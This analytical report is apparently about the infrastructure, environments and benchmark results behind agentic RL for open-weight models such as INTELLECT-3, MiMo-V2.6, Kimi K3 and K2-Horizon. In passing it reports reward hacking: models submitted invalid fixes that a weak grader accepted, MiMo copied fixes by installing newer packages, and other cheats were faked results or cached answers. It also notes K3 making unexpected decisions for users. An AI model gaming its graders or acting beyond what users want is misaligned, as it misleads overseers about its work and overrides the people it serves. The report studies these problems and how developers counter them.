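Amazon learned such lessons through failures. It started with one of its own managed services, which initially allowed only 1,000 sessions at a time and couldn't load the images the tasks needed. After the team built Sandman, a burst of requests from one evaluation disrupted other teams' work on the same cluster. In a stress test, cancelled requests left 5,904 unused sandboxes, which the system removed only when the job ended. In the last of the four groups of training runs, 12 of 39 runs had trouble getting new sandboxes past the cluster's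 admission checks.

Some faults corrupt grades without causing an obvious failure. Yan and colleagues ran the correct repairs for all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks under different conditions, and 15 passed under some and failed under others. Eleven of the 15 gave a different result when the sandbox had no outside network access. An earlier version of Sandman could also report a failed command as successful, and the surviving records don't show how often it did.

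However, Amazon has now published this experience too. The paper documents 41 operational problems with their causes and fixes, and the team plans to open-source the main components. Sandman has 15 authors, while the DSec report has more than 100. Author counts are a poor measure of labour, but these suggest that a team of ordinary size can build a service adequate for smaller runs. Sandman's peak of 11,858 sandboxes was about 3% of DeepSeek's.

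A copier also doesn't need the fastest sandboxes. In three groups of runs, Amazon's training software spent 65% to 78% of its time waiting for finished rollouts, but in a more detailed trace, getting sandboxes for the agents took at most 0.9% of the time. Running the tests took 8% to 11% when there was one test suite. *LEGO-RL* (2026), on another system for training coding agents, likewise reports that setup and grading take little time on average but occasionally cause long delays. But *The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that startup matters more for short tasks, where it can take up most of the rollout.

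### Replacing execution with a simulation

In *SWE-World*, Sun, Song and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid running the code at all. The agent still reads and edits real files, which needs almost no computing power. When it tries to run a program, a language model predicts what the program would print. A second model predicts the results of the final tests and gives the reward.

The predictions are good enough to be useful but clearly worse than real execution. An agent based on MiniMax-M2.1 solved 68.4% of SWE-bench Verified when it could run its code. When it used a simulator instead, it solved 60.2% with the 72-billion-parameter version and 55.2% with the 32-billion-parameter one. The larger simulated grader matched the real test results 77% of the time, and about 22% of the patches it accepted were wrong.

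These errors did little harm when the researchers only wanted trajectories for a model to imitate. They fine-tuned one model on 5,700 trajectories from the simulation and another on 5,700 from real containers. The first solved 52.2% of SWE-bench Verified and the second 51.4%, a difference of four tasks. Not having to install software also let them use repositories that are hard to get running. They collected 16,600 tasks from 3,763 repositories, compared with 1,429 repositories in SWE-rebench.

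RL is more sensitive to a bad grader. RL with a simulated grader that reasoned before giving its verdict raised a 32-billion-parameter model from 52.0% to 55.0%. When the grader gave its verdict without reasoning, the model soon learned to submit short, invalid fixes that the grader accepted. No matching RL run used real execution, so it is unclear how much of the possible gain the simulation captured.

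The method also doesn't remove the need for containers, because Sun and colleagues trained both simulators on records of real execution. The simulators need the correct fix for each task too, although the agent never sees it. They run on GPUs, whereas ordinary sandboxes run on CPUs, which cost Amazon only a few percent as much. A copier who already has many GPUs but no container system might find the method worthwhile. Most others would be replacing cheap CPUs with more GPUs, which are the expensive part of the system.

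### Sandboxes without containers

*SWE-MiniSandbox* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) still runs code for real, but with less overhead. It gives each rollout a private folder and uses basic Linux features to hide the rest of the machine from it. The rollouts share one installation of Python, so the system stores only each task's own packages and code.

| | Containers | SWE-MiniSandbox |
|---|---|---|
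| Storage for 50,000 SWE-smith tasks | 295 GB | 13.5 GB |
| Storage for SWE-bench Verified | 605 GB | 89 GB |
| Average setup time in a 3B training run | 89 seconds | 24 seconds |
| 3B model's SWE-bench Verified score after RL | 8.6% | 9.2% |
| 7B model's score after RL | 12.4% | 11.8% |

The scores are effectively the same, so the lighter sandboxes did not visibly harm training. But the models are small and their scores are low, and a stronger model might benefit more from features the lighter sandboxes lack.

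Most of the speed advantage disappeared when Yuan and colleagues ran 256 environments on one machine. Setup took 116 seconds, compared with 124 with containers, and whole rollouts were slower (551 seconds compared with 431). Spreading the same 256 environments over two machines brought setup back down to 21 seconds. Only about 20,000 of the 50,000 SWE-smith tasks worked with the default installation commands, and the researchers left the rest out of training.

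The weaker isolation is a greater concern for a laboratory training capable agents. Yuan and colleagues warn against using SWE-MiniSandbox for untrusted code or for tasks that change the operating system, and suggest using containers for tasks that need stronger protection. DeepSeek's agents crashed kernels and damaged a file system even on a platform with more protection than SWE-MiniSandbox. SWE-MiniSandbox therefore suits a university group training a small model on Python repairs better than a company trying to match a frontier agent.

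## INTELLECT-3, Xiaomi MiMo and publicly released environments

Most developers of open models release only the weights. A competitor can then run the model or use it as a teacher, but still has no tasks or graders for RL. A few developers now publish their tasks and graders too, which could let a latecomer train on good environments without buying or building any.

### INTELLECT-3

Prime Intellect, a startup in San Francisco, released INTELLECT-3 in late 2025, along with its training software and environments. The model has 106 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active for each token (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025, *INTELLECT-3*). Prime Intellect started from GLM-4.5-Air-Base, an open-weight model from Zhipu, and added two rounds of SFT and an RL run.

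The first SFT round used about 217 billion tokens of public data, much of it reasoning generated by DeepSeek-R1-0528, another open-weight model. The second round added about 3 billion tokens of agentic work, more than half of which came from running the DeepSeek model in public environments. The RL run then used six kinds of task.

| Kind of task | Number of tasks | Grader |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 21,200 | A rule compares answers, and a judging model rechecks those it rejects |
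| Science | 29,300 | A rule and a judging model |
| Logic puzzles and games | 11,600 | Programs adapted from an earlier public collection |
| Programming puzzles | 8,600 | Up to 15 tests per problem |
| Web research | 2,200 | Correct or incorrect final answer |
| Repairing code | Drawn from public collections | The repository's own tests |

Each environment is a small Python package that contains the tasks, the code that runs an attempt and the scoring functions. Another developer can install one without adopting the rest of Prime Intellect's system. The training software, prime-rl, is also public.

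The project, including trial runs, took two months on 512 H200 chips. If all of them ran the entire time, they used about 740,000 GPU-hours, which would cost $1.5 million at $2 per GPU-hour. Each RL step involved 4,096 rollouts and took about 25 minutes on 480 chips. That is about 200 GPU-hours, or $400 at the same rate.

### What RL added to INTELLECT-3

The next table compares INTELLECT-3 with GLM-4.5-Air, which is Zhipu's own finished version of the same base model, and with the DeepSeek model that generated much of the SFT data.

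| Benchmark | INTELLECT-3 | GLM-4.5-Air | DeepSeek-R1-0528 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 90.8 | 84.6 | 83.2 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 88.0 | 82.0 | 73.4 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming puzzles) | 69.3 | 61.5 | 62.5 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 74.4 | 73.3 | 77.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 14.6 | 13.3 | 15.9 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 81.9 | 73.9 | 75.3 |

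An outside company using public environments therefore got higher scores on these tests from Zhipu's base model than Zhipu had. But the lead over GLM-4.5-Air combines the effects of SFT and RL. Senghaas and colleagues plot scores that generally rise during RL, but their final table doesn't include the model's scores from after SFT and before RL. INTELLECT-3 beat its main teacher by 8 points on one year's AIME and 15 on the other, which suggests that RL contributed something beyond imitation in mathematics. This is weak evidence, because a student with a good base model can surpass its teacher through SFT alone.

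None of the six benchmarks tests agentic work. The clearest agentic result comes from a side experiment in web research, in which the team fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 884 examples and then gave it 122 steps of RL. The model learned the task, which shows that the environment works, but the team reports only its reward during training and no score on an outside benchmark. INTELLECT-3 is therefore good evidence that a startup can run large-scale RL with public tools, but it offers little evidence that public environments can reproduce a leader's agentic skill.

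### The Environments Hub

Prime Intellect had opened a public registry for such packages in August 2025, and argued in *Environments Hub* (2025) that each new environment makes open models more competitive. Two months later, its *Scaling Our Open-Source Environments Program* (2025) reported more than 400 environments and evaluations from outside contributors and set a target of thousands. By the time of the INTELLECT-3 paper there were over 500, and the model had used only a small fraction of them.

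It is unclear whether the Hub has reached its target. Prime Intellect advertises "hundreds of verified environments" in the documentation for its command-line tool, which could mean the whole collection or only the part that has been checked. The number of environments is a poor measure of their usefulness, because a single package can hold 29,300 science questions or one puzzle, and some packages are benchmarks that nobody should train on.

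Quality probably varies a lot too. Zhang and colleagues audited SWE-Gym and judged that more than half its tasks had a test that rejects correct fixes. Nobody appears to have audited the Hub in the same way, but several of its coding environments load tasks from older collections built similarly to SWE-Gym. At least one strong developer, the Chinese phone and electric car maker Xiaomi, has used tasks from Prime Intellect and other public sources in training after filtering them.

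### Xiaomi's release

Xiaomi released its MiMo-V2.6 models in September 2026, as TechNode reported in *Xiaomi open-sources MiMo-V2.6 models after scaling reinforcement learning* (2026). The larger one, MiMo-V2.6-Pro, became the highest-scoring open-weight model on an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, according to Franzen's *'Better than DeepSeek'* (2026). Xiaomi also published a 9-billion-parameter model, an RL framework and a set of environments, which it describes in *MiMo-V2.6* (2026).

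| Domain | Kind of work | Tasks | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Software engineering | 3,000 | Tests |
| Cybersecurity | Reproducing known vulnerabilities | 1,000 | Fixed rules |
| General | Office and other knowledge work | 1,000 | Rubrics |
| Visual | Building websites | 2,000 | Visual grading |

All the counts are approximate. Xiaomi also mentions about 1,000 music-composition tasks. Some descriptions of the release list 989 environments, which may be the exact size of one of the sets that Xiaomi rounds to 1,000. Xiaomi calls the environments open source, but each set's licence determines how a competitor may use it.

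The 7,000 tasks in the four published sets would cost $1.4 million to $14 million at the usual vendor prices, but a large run needs many more. Xiaomi trained its big models on 1,568 tasks per step, so the published sets would fill fewer than five steps without repetition. Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on RL for the Pro model.

The 9B model's results show how useful the published tasks can be for training. Xiaomi first fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on 77.4 billion tokens of data generated by its larger models, then ran RL separately in each domain, so the RL scores below come from several specialized models.

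| Benchmark | Qwen3.5-9B | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 60.0 | 61.1 | 66.2 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 32.0 | 44.6 | 47.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 27.0 | 37.1 | 52.8 |
| AutomationBench (office workflows) | 5.0 | 30.3 | 33.1 |
| JobBench (professional tasks) | 2.6 | 18.3 | 25.2 |
| Xiaomi's cybersecurity test | 5.7 | 31.3 | 47.0 |

Across the 11 benchmarks Xiaomi reports, SFT added an average of 16 points and RL another 7.5. RL added an average of 10 points on Xiaomi's four internal tests, which resemble the training tasks, and 6 on the seven public ones. So some of the improvement is specific to these kinds of task, but a good part of it carries over to others. The gain of almost 16 points on Terminal-Bench is striking because Xiaomi lists that benchmark under the general domain, whose training set has only about 1,000 tasks and focuses on knowledge work.

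The skills also carried over to other harnesses. In a separate experiment, Xiaomi trained the 9B model on coding tasks in four simple harnesses and tested it in three others, including Codex and Claude Code. RL raised the model's SWE-bench Verified score by 1.4 to 3.6 points in the harnesses it hadn't trained in, compared with 1.2 to 6.2 points in those it had. Someone using the environments to copy these skills would therefore not be tied to Xiaomi's software.

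The fine-tuned 9B model may be as useful to a small laboratory as the environments are, because fine-tuning has already solved much of the cold-start problem, most clearly in cybersecurity.

A release like this can also pass on a closed model's skills. Anthropic says Xiaomi used Claude to produce training data and rebuild developers' environments. If any of that material helped train MiMo, other developers can now benefit from it without querying Claude.

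### Rewards that need a judging model

About 4,000 of Xiaomi's 7,000 tasks have graders that anyone can run as they are. The coding tasks use tests. In the cybersecurity tasks, the agent must write an input that triggers a particular bug, and an automatic grader checks that the resulting crash has the right type and location. A complex program may have dozens of other bugs, and crashes from those don't count.

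Downloading the other 3,000 tasks is not enough to use them. The general tasks come with rubrics of yes-or-no items. Code can check some items, such as a database value or a file format, but a language model has to judge the rest. In its main runs, Xiaomi used MiMo-V2.6-SFT, a pre-RL version of its own model, running on its own servers. This model was not among the three in Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* collection on Hugging Face at launch. For open-ended visual work in those runs, Xiaomi also had a judge compare all the attempts at a task, so the reward for a website depended on how good the other attempts were.

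An environment without its grader can still produce trajectories for SFT, as OpenThoughts-Agent showed, but it can't be used for RL. If the rubric is public and the judge isn't, a copier can substitute another judge, but this may change what the model learns. For example, if Xiaomi's judge passed 2 of 16 attempts at a task, a more lenient judge might pass all 16 and leave the model with nothing to learn from them. A judge that misses different flaws would also reward different exploits.

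Xiaomi reduced this problem by looking for rubric items on which different judging models disagreed, since disagreement suggests ambiguous wording. It also had an agent review attempts by models of varying ability and revise rubrics that were too strict or too loose. Rubrics that several judging models interpret the same way should give more consistent scores when a different model does the judging.

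Running the judge also costs money. Grading took 12.7% of the computing cost of RL for MiMo-V2.6-Pro, or about $330,000. Xiaomi graded far more attempts in that run than a small laboratory would, and it used agents to compare the quality even of solutions that had already passed tests.

Judges were less of an obstacle for INTELLECT-3. Its mathematics environment grades answers with a fixed rule, but the rule rejected a noticeable number of correct ones, so a small public model, CompassVerifier-7B, rechecks the rejected answers. Its web research environment depends on an outside company, Serper, for search. The search results can change from one month to the next, so two developers who install the same package may not be training on quite the same tasks.

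### Why developers publish environments or keep them

By publishing, Prime Intellect gets work from contributors that it would otherwise have to pay for in full. It offered hundreds of thousands of dollars in grants and hoped for thousands of environments, or perhaps a few hundred dollars per environment. Vendors charge about that much for a single task, though many contributors to the Hub are adapting existing benchmarks rather than writing new material.

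Free environments also create demand for Prime Intellect's paid services. According to Sacra's *Prime Intellect*, the company runs a marketplace for computing power and has added managed training. Prime Intellect's *Introducing Lab* (2026) announced a platform that connects the Hub to paid training and evaluation, so a customer can choose an environment and rent the chips to train a model on it. Nvidia, which sells the chips, helps govern a similar open project, Hugging Face's *OpenEnv*. So does Mercor, which sells training data to laboratories and can still charge for data supplied in a shared format.

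Xiaomi's motives are less obvious. It says it wants to give researchers a common baseline, and a leading open release also raises the phone and car maker's profile in AI. Xiaomi gives up little, because the published tasks are a small sample and rivals would need far more to match its larger models.

The tasks that developers keep private are probably the more valuable ones. Xiaomi's wider coding collection includes real requests from its own employees, from routine debugging to new features. It also includes tasks licensed from vendors, which Xiaomi may have no right to publish. Some of Prime Intellect's customers also have reason to keep their environments private. Intel Capital, which invested in Prime Intellect, promotes it by saying that businesses can train on their own products and build "a compounding moat". Under that business model, the tools are public but customers keep the tasks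 that give them an advantage.

### How public environments lose value

An environment can stop being useful simply because models get better at its tasks. If a model solves a task with probability p on each attempt, a group of N attempts contains both successes and failures with probability

1 − p^N − (1 − p)^N

In a group of 16 attempts at a task, the chance of seeing both successes and failures is nearly 100% if the model succeeds 70% of the time, but it drops to 56% at a 95% success rate and 15% at 99%. A model that solves each of Xiaomi's 3,000 coding tasks 99% of the time would learn from only about 450 of them on each pass. Prime Intellect stops sampling a task once every attempt succeeds, and Xiaomi discards groups in which all attempts get the same result.

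This kind of ageing affects the leader first, so old public environments are much more useful for catching up than for getting ahead. The difficulty labels age too, because Prime Intellect rated most of its questions by how often 4-billion-parameter Qwen models from 2025 solved them. A question labelled "hard" may be easy for a current model.

Xiaomi's results suggest how quickly this can happen with a popular type of task. Before OpenThoughts-Agent trained it, Qwen3-8B solved 13.7% of a SWE-bench Verified sample in the harness where it scored highest. Qwen3.5-9B, a newer model of similar size, started at 60.0%, and Xiaomi's supervised fine-tuning on 77.4 billion tokens added only 1.1 points. The same training added 32 points on Xiaomi's own coding test. Either Qwen's developers had already trained the newer model well on this kind of public repair task, or it had memorised some of the answers,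 or both.

Publishing an environment makes models more likely to memorise it. A closed laboratory's hidden tests are hard to recover from its model's outputs, but the download for a published environment usually includes its hidden tests. These tests and public records of successful attempts can then end up in later models' training data. Developers can remove known files from that data, but copies and rewritten versions are harder to find.

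Exposure doesn't always make a task useless. ProgramBench, which Meta released in May 2026, has agents rebuild running programs, much as RecreationWorld does. All 200 programs are open source, so models may have seen the original code. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* argues that a model may still be unable to recall that code from the program's behaviour. It compares this to the "reversal curse", in which a model that has learned that A is B can fail to infer that B is A. Vetto builds tasks of this kind, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the argument is plausible for large programs, which are hard to reproduce in full from memory.

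Graders become less reliable as models learn to exploit them. Before training, Xiaomi had an agent search each environment for ways to cheat, starting from tricks that MiMo had already used, such as installing a newer version of a package and copying the fix. The agent found many more. Xiaomi fixed these weaknesses and reran the agent, which kept finding new ones for several rounds until it could find none. Xiaomi still audits attempts during training because an improved model may find new shortcuts. A downloaded environment won't include later fixes unless its publisher keeps releasing them.

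Publishing environments also lets outsiders fix them. Vetto's 50 new tasks follow Meta's format but add checks for duplicate tests, faulty environments and ways to cheat. A closed laboratory has to find all such faults itself or pay a vendor to.

On balance, the ageing of tasks favours developers that can keep making harder ones over those that rely on a fixed collection, however large. Some developers outside the leading laboratories can do this too. Xiaomi has described how its agents turn existing code into tasks and then lengthen them by adding requirements and dependencies, and OpenSWE's developers have released their whole pipeline. New bug fixes in the growing body of public code will also continue to supply raw material. A follower will have more trouble replacing tasks based on a company's internal work or its users' requests, because no public source supplies new ones.

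## Kimi K3, K2-Horizon and how close open-weight agents come

Training environments matter much less for teaching a model mathematics and science than for training an agent. If private tasks and graders are a strong barrier that keeps the leading laboratories ahead, open-weight models should therefore trail the best closed models by more on agentic tests than on reasoning tests of the same date. A shortage of chips or a smaller model would presumably hold a follower back on both kinds of test.

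In July 2026, Moonshot released Kimi K3 and published the model's scores on dozens of tests beside those of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which Moonshot called the most powerful proprietary models.

### How Moonshot trained K3 as an agent

K3 was the largest open-weight model when it came out, with 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active for each token. Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), describes RL in three domains (general, agentic and coding) and at several levels of reasoning effort. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, on the engineering blog codepointer, goes through the report's methods step by step.

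After SFT, Moonshot used RL to train nine complete models, one for each combination of three domains and three effort levels. To teach effort, it gave every problem a token budget and a reward of −1 to any attempt that exceeded it. It then combined the nine models into one. A student model made its own attempts, and each token it wrote earned a reward of

r = clip(log π_T(token) − log π_S(token))

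Here π_S is the probability the student gave the token, π_T is the probability from the teacher that matches the task's domain and effort level, and clip cuts off extreme values. The student therefore becomes more likely to write tokens that the teacher favours. DeepSeek combined its V4 specialists in a similar way.

Moonshot designed its graders assuming that the model would cheat. When the task is to speed up a GPU program, the grader checks that the result is correct and compares its speed with that of an expert's version. It also penalises tricks such as storing the answers to repeated inputs or calculating with less precision. A web development project scores zero if it fails to build or if the model has faked the result.

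Moonshot also varied the harness between groups of tasks. It built the harness from interchangeable modules for tools, prompts, memory and so on, which it could arrange to work like Kimi Code, Claude Code or Codex. K3 scored 67.5% on DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark, in Moonshot's own harness and 67.3% in a simpler public one, so its skill evidently doesn't depend on one harness.

### 51 million sandboxes

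According to codepointer, training and evaluating K3 took 51,219,741 sandboxes. That is less unusual than it sounds, since one of the production units that Huang and colleagues describe at DeepSeek would start that many in about 17 days.

Moonshot's use of 1,505,678 images is more impressive. An image is a saved disk with the software and files a sandbox starts from. Moonshot used about 33 times as many images as OpenSWE has environments. Building them would have cost about $30 million at OpenSWE's $19.66 per environment, or about $300 million at $200 each, the bottom of the vendors' usual range. The number of tasks could be higher or lower, since one image can serve several tasks and one task may need several images. Still, Moonshot very probably had models build most of the images, as DeepSeek does.

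The sandboxes ran on AgentENV, which gives each one its own microVM. Containers had suffered crashes and deadlocks when agents behaved aggressively. AgentENV does three things that matter for RL:

- It pauses sandboxes. Moonshot ends a round of attempts once a set share of them has finished, and continues the rest in the next round. Saving a sandbox takes 133 milliseconds and resuming it takes 49. A paused sandbox uses no memory or processor time, which saves a lot because the sandbox may spend 98% of its life waiting for the model to write.
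- It copies sandboxes, so a grader can run its checks on a copy without disturbing the original.
- It saves snapshots from which an attempt can continue after a failure.

Moonshot and the open-source group kvcache-ai released AgentENV on July 27 under the permissive MIT licence (Open Source For You, *Moonshot AI, kvcache-ai Open Source AgentENV To Scale Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). The project's documentation (kvcache-ai, *AgentENV*) describes production use with 1.5 million images, so this is the system Moonshot relied on rather than a demonstration version. But the repository contains no RL code, and users have to supply their own tasks and graders.

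Moonshot therefore gave away most of the infrastructure, one of the four inputs a copier needs. It also made trajectories, another of the four, much easier to get, because K3 returns its reasoning along with its answers and anyone with enough hardware can run it as a teacher model.

### K3 beside the closed models

The scores below are percentages from Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model that Zhipu released before K3.

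| Test | K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 93.5 | 92.6 | 94.1 | 91.2 |
| CritPt (research-level physics) | 23.4 | 28.6 | 32.3 | 20.9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | 43.5 | 53.3 | 44.5 | – |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.3 | 88.0 | 88.8 | 82.7 |
| SWE-Marathon (long coding tasks) | 42.0 | 35.0 | 39.0 | 13.0 |
| DeepSWE | 67.5 | 70.0 | 73.0 | 46.2 |
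| AutomationBench (office workflows) | 30.8 | 29.1 | 29.7 | 12.9 |
| OSWorld-Verified (computer use) | 84.8 | 85.0 | 83.0 | – |
| OSWorld 2.0 (long computer tasks) | 58.3 | 66.1 | 62.6 | – |

K3's two best-looking results, on Terminal-Bench and SWE-Marathon, are weak evidence. Terminal-Bench no longer separates strong models well. GLM-5.2 is only 6 points behind Sol on it, but 27 points behind on DeepSWE. On SWE-Marathon, K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 (40.0%) by 2 points, but Moonshot ran an adapted version of the test, with the GPU tasks recalibrated for the H20, a chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. Fable 5 scored below the older Opus 4.8, probably because Fable 5's safeguards rerouted 35% of the tasks to a weaker model.

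Averaging over many tests is a fairer way to use the table. The gap on each test is the higher of the Fable 5 and Sol scores minus the open-weight model's score. The next table gives the average gaps across all non-vision tests on which Moonshot reports a percentage or similar score for both K3 and GLM-5.2.

| Kind of test | Number of tests | K3's average gap | GLM-5.2's average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
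| Reasoning and knowledge | 3 | 2.8 points | 5.6 points |
| Coding | 9 | 2.2 points | 14.6 points |
| Other agentic work | 14 | 1.3 points | 10.4 points |

Of the two models, only GLM-5.2 shows the pattern that a barrier would produce, with agentic and coding gaps two to three times its reasoning gap. K3 trails by slightly more on reasoning than on agentic work. Including Humanity's Last Exam, for which GLM-5.2 has no score, widens K3's reasoning gap to 4.6 points.

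Three reasoning tests are a very small sample, and K3's entire gap on them comes from CritPt. A 5-point gap also means more near the top of a scale than in the middle, but converting the scores to odds doesn't change the result for K3. Sol's odds of solving a CritPt problem are about 1.6 times K3's, while on OSWorld 2.0, where K3 has its largest agentic deficit, Fable 5's odds are about 1.4 times K3's.

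Several of GLM-5.2's coding scores come from Zhipu's own release post, so careless testing by a rival is unlikely to explain its result. One agentic test, OfficeQA Pro, seems unfair to GLM-5.2 because it presents documents as images, and Moonshot lists no vision scores for the model. Without that test, the agentic gap is still 9 points.

So at least one capable open-weight developer was much further behind in agentic work than in reasoning, while another had almost caught up in both. Zhipu reported over 10,000 coding environments for the earlier GLM-5, and Moonshot used 1.5 million images, which is consistent with environments explaining the difference. But K3 is also a larger model, and nobody has published an experiment that separates the effect of environments from that of model size.

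### How far to trust the scores

Moonshot ran many of these tests itself, and outsiders ran some. On the seven agentic tests where all the percentages come from outside evaluators or public leaderboards, K3 trails by an average of 1.4 points. On the other 13, including those without a GLM-5.2 score, it trails by an average of 1.1. The difference is too small to suggest that Moonshot inflated its own results.

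Outsiders also compared models directly on two tests of professional work. On the usual Elo scale, Fable 5 would win about 59% of comparisons with K3 on GDPval-AA and 55% on AA-Briefcase. codepointer reports that K3 scored 57.1 on Artificial Analysis's general index, compared with 59.9 for Fable 5, 58.9 for Sol and 51.1 for GLM-5.2.

The gap to Fable 5 may be wider than the scores show, because Fable 5's safeguards affected other tests too. On Agents' Last Exam, 40% of Fable 5's tasks were marked as downgraded. A copier competing for customers would care about the model as Anthropic sells it, but these scores are too low to reflect what Anthropic's training achieved.

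Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), concedes that K3 has a "noticeable gap in user experience" compared with Fable 5 and Sol, a shortfall that Moonshot's benchmarks miss. It also warns that K3 may make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf, and attributes this to training that emphasised long, difficult tasks. A grader that rewards finishing the job does not train the model to stop and ask what the user wants. If the leaders' graders handle this better, customers would notice the advantage before it appeared on a leaderboard.

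### A wider gap in security

The largest agentic gap appeared in tests run outside Moonshot. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested K3 in July with the UK's AI Security Institute. One test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours.

| Result | K3 | Most capable US models | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
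| Average step reached, out of 32 | 17 | 28.5 | 11 |
| Attempts that completed the scenario | 1 in 10 | 6 and 7 in 10 | – |
| Most severe outcome on an exploit benchmark | 0 of 41 tasks | 20 of 41 on average | 0 of 41 tasks |

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that GLM-5.2 scored zero. The closed models ran with their safeguards off, so the comparison reflects what they can do rather than what customers can get from them. Ten attempts is a small sample, but luck would rarely produce a difference as large as one success against seven.

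Small differences in reliability per step become large differences in completion rate over a long scenario. If each of the 32 steps succeeds independently with probability p, and one failure ends the attempt, the chance of finishing is p³². A model that finishes 10% of the time has p ≈ 0.93, and one that finishes 70% of the time has p ≈ 0.99, a gap of 6 points per step that would not stand out on most benchmarks. This simple model predicts that they would complete about 12 and 27 steps on average, roughly in line with the measured 17 and 28.5.

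Task length can't be the whole explanation, because K3 did well on SWE-Marathon, which also consists of long tasks. K3 never reached the most severe outcome on the exploit tasks, while the leading models did so about half the time, so it apparently lacks some skill specific to security.

An earlier Moonshot model had the same weakness. When CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, it found only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in security and mathematical reasoning. Open-weight models as a group have been catching up. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) describes an analysis by the UK institute that found the gap in security skills had already shrunk during 2026, before the institute tested K3.

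### K2-Horizon

K2-Horizon is a family of six models released in November 2026 by Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi. It is unrelated to Moonshot's Kimi K2. The university published the weights, the pretraining data, the training code, checkpoints from every stage and the pipelines that generated the later training data. The largest model has 375 billion parameters, less than a seventh as many as K3, and 23 billion of them are active for each token.

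*K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a recipe much like Moonshot's. The team added agentic trajectories midway through training instead of at the end. It then used RL to train five experts, for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and following instructions while admitting ignorance. The experts trained in settings such as a sandbox, a search engine or a conversation with a simulated user. The team then merged the experts' weights, which took a few minutes and kept most of the gains. Finally, it used SFT to fix remaining weaknesses, such as trouble with unfamiliar harnesses. RL took 4.7 days and SFT took another 8.6.

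The flagship scored 65.3% on Toolathlon-Verified, a test of tool use, above GPT-5.6 Terra and close to GPT-5.6 Luna. It also beat both on τ³-Banking, a customer-service test. The team identifies expert scientific reasoning, measured by Humanity's Last Exam and CritPt, as the model's main gap, even though they had trained an RL expert for it. This is again the opposite of what we would expect if environments were a strong barrier, since the model would then lag more on agentic tasks than on reasoning.

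But Terra and Luna are not the strongest closed models. In Moonshot's table, Sol scores 74.9% and Fable 5 scores 77.9% on Toolathlon-Verified, so K2-Horizon was roughly 10 to 13 points behind the strongest July models. By November, OpenAI had moved the frontier further by replacing GPT-5.6 Sol with models such as GPT-6.1 Sol. K2-Horizon shows that a university can come near a leading company's lesser models in agentic work within months. Its weakness in science could also come from its size, because it is smaller than most of the open-weight models its developers compared it with.

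### What could explain each gap

Computing power is the best explanation for the gap in expert reasoning. Hard science questions depend on broad knowledge, which a model gets mostly from pretraining, the stage that used most of K2-Horizon's compute. Moonshot was evidently short of chips, since it had to pause new subscriptions after K3's launch for lack of compute, according to genaiassembling in *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) estimate in *Sovereign by necessity?* that the cost of leading models grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year, so a follower with a fixed budget falls behind quickly. Agentic RL seems to need less compute. Moonshot could fit an RL experiment with million-token contexts on a few hundred GPUs, according to codepointer.

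Model size is harder to judge because Anthropic and OpenAI don't publish theirs. K2-Horizon's 36-billion-parameter model activates a seventh as many parameters per token as its 32-billion-parameter one, yet the two scored within a few points of each other after training on the same data. The number of active parameters therefore matters less than one might expect, at least at that scale. Total size may still explain part of K3's lead over GLM-5.2 and K2-Horizon.

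Distillation could produce the pattern K3 has. Developers of closed models hide the models' reasoning but can't hide their actions, so a copier would now find it easier to collect agentic skill than scientific reasoning. Anthropic and the US government accuse Moonshot of collecting such outputs on a large scale. K3's agentic scores therefore don't prove that Moonshot built K3's skills with its own environments, although its 51 million sandboxes make imitation alone an implausible explanation.

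The security results also fit this account, and The Decoder suggests distillation as a possible reason for them. Commercial versions of closed models refuse many exploit-development requests or route them to a weaker model, so developers can collect few good trajectories from them. If Moonshot relied on Claude for other agentic skills, it would have had to rely most on its own training for security.

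A simpler possibility is that Moonshot didn't put much effort into security. Its model card includes no security benchmark apart from some tasks in its internal coding test. Environments for security work are available, including Xiaomi's public set. If the gap comes from Moonshot's priorities, it could close with the next model.

Training environments remain a plausible cause of K3's deficits in office and professional work. K3 trails Fable 5 by 6.6 points on OfficeQA Pro, 5.3 on Legal Research Bench and 7.8 on OSWorld 2.0, and good tasks of these kinds are expensive to make and hard to grade. It trails by only 0.2 points on OSWorld-Verified, an older computer-use benchmark for which several open projects have built training tasks. However, the pattern is inconsistent, because K3 slightly leads both closed models on SpreadsheetBench 2 and AutomationBench, which also test office work.

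The contrast between the two OSWorld benchmarks could equally come from training aimed at known tests. Developers had more time to prepare for the older one, and a model that has practised on similar tasks will look closer to the frontier than it is. Some of K3's results count against this explanation. It trails Fable 5 by 4 points on Moonshot's own coding benchmark, where one would expect it to look best, and it still does well on tests that outsiders ran. Tests on unfamiliar work would be more convincing, but Moonshot's model card includes neither the Remote Labor Index, which uses real freelance projects, nor the time horizons that the research group METR measures.

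K2-Horizon's developers published checkpoints from every stage of training, so anyone can measure how much of its agentic score the model had before RL and how much training in the environments added. Researchers could also restart training from the same checkpoint with fewer environments, or with trajectories from a different teacher, and see which change lowers the score most.
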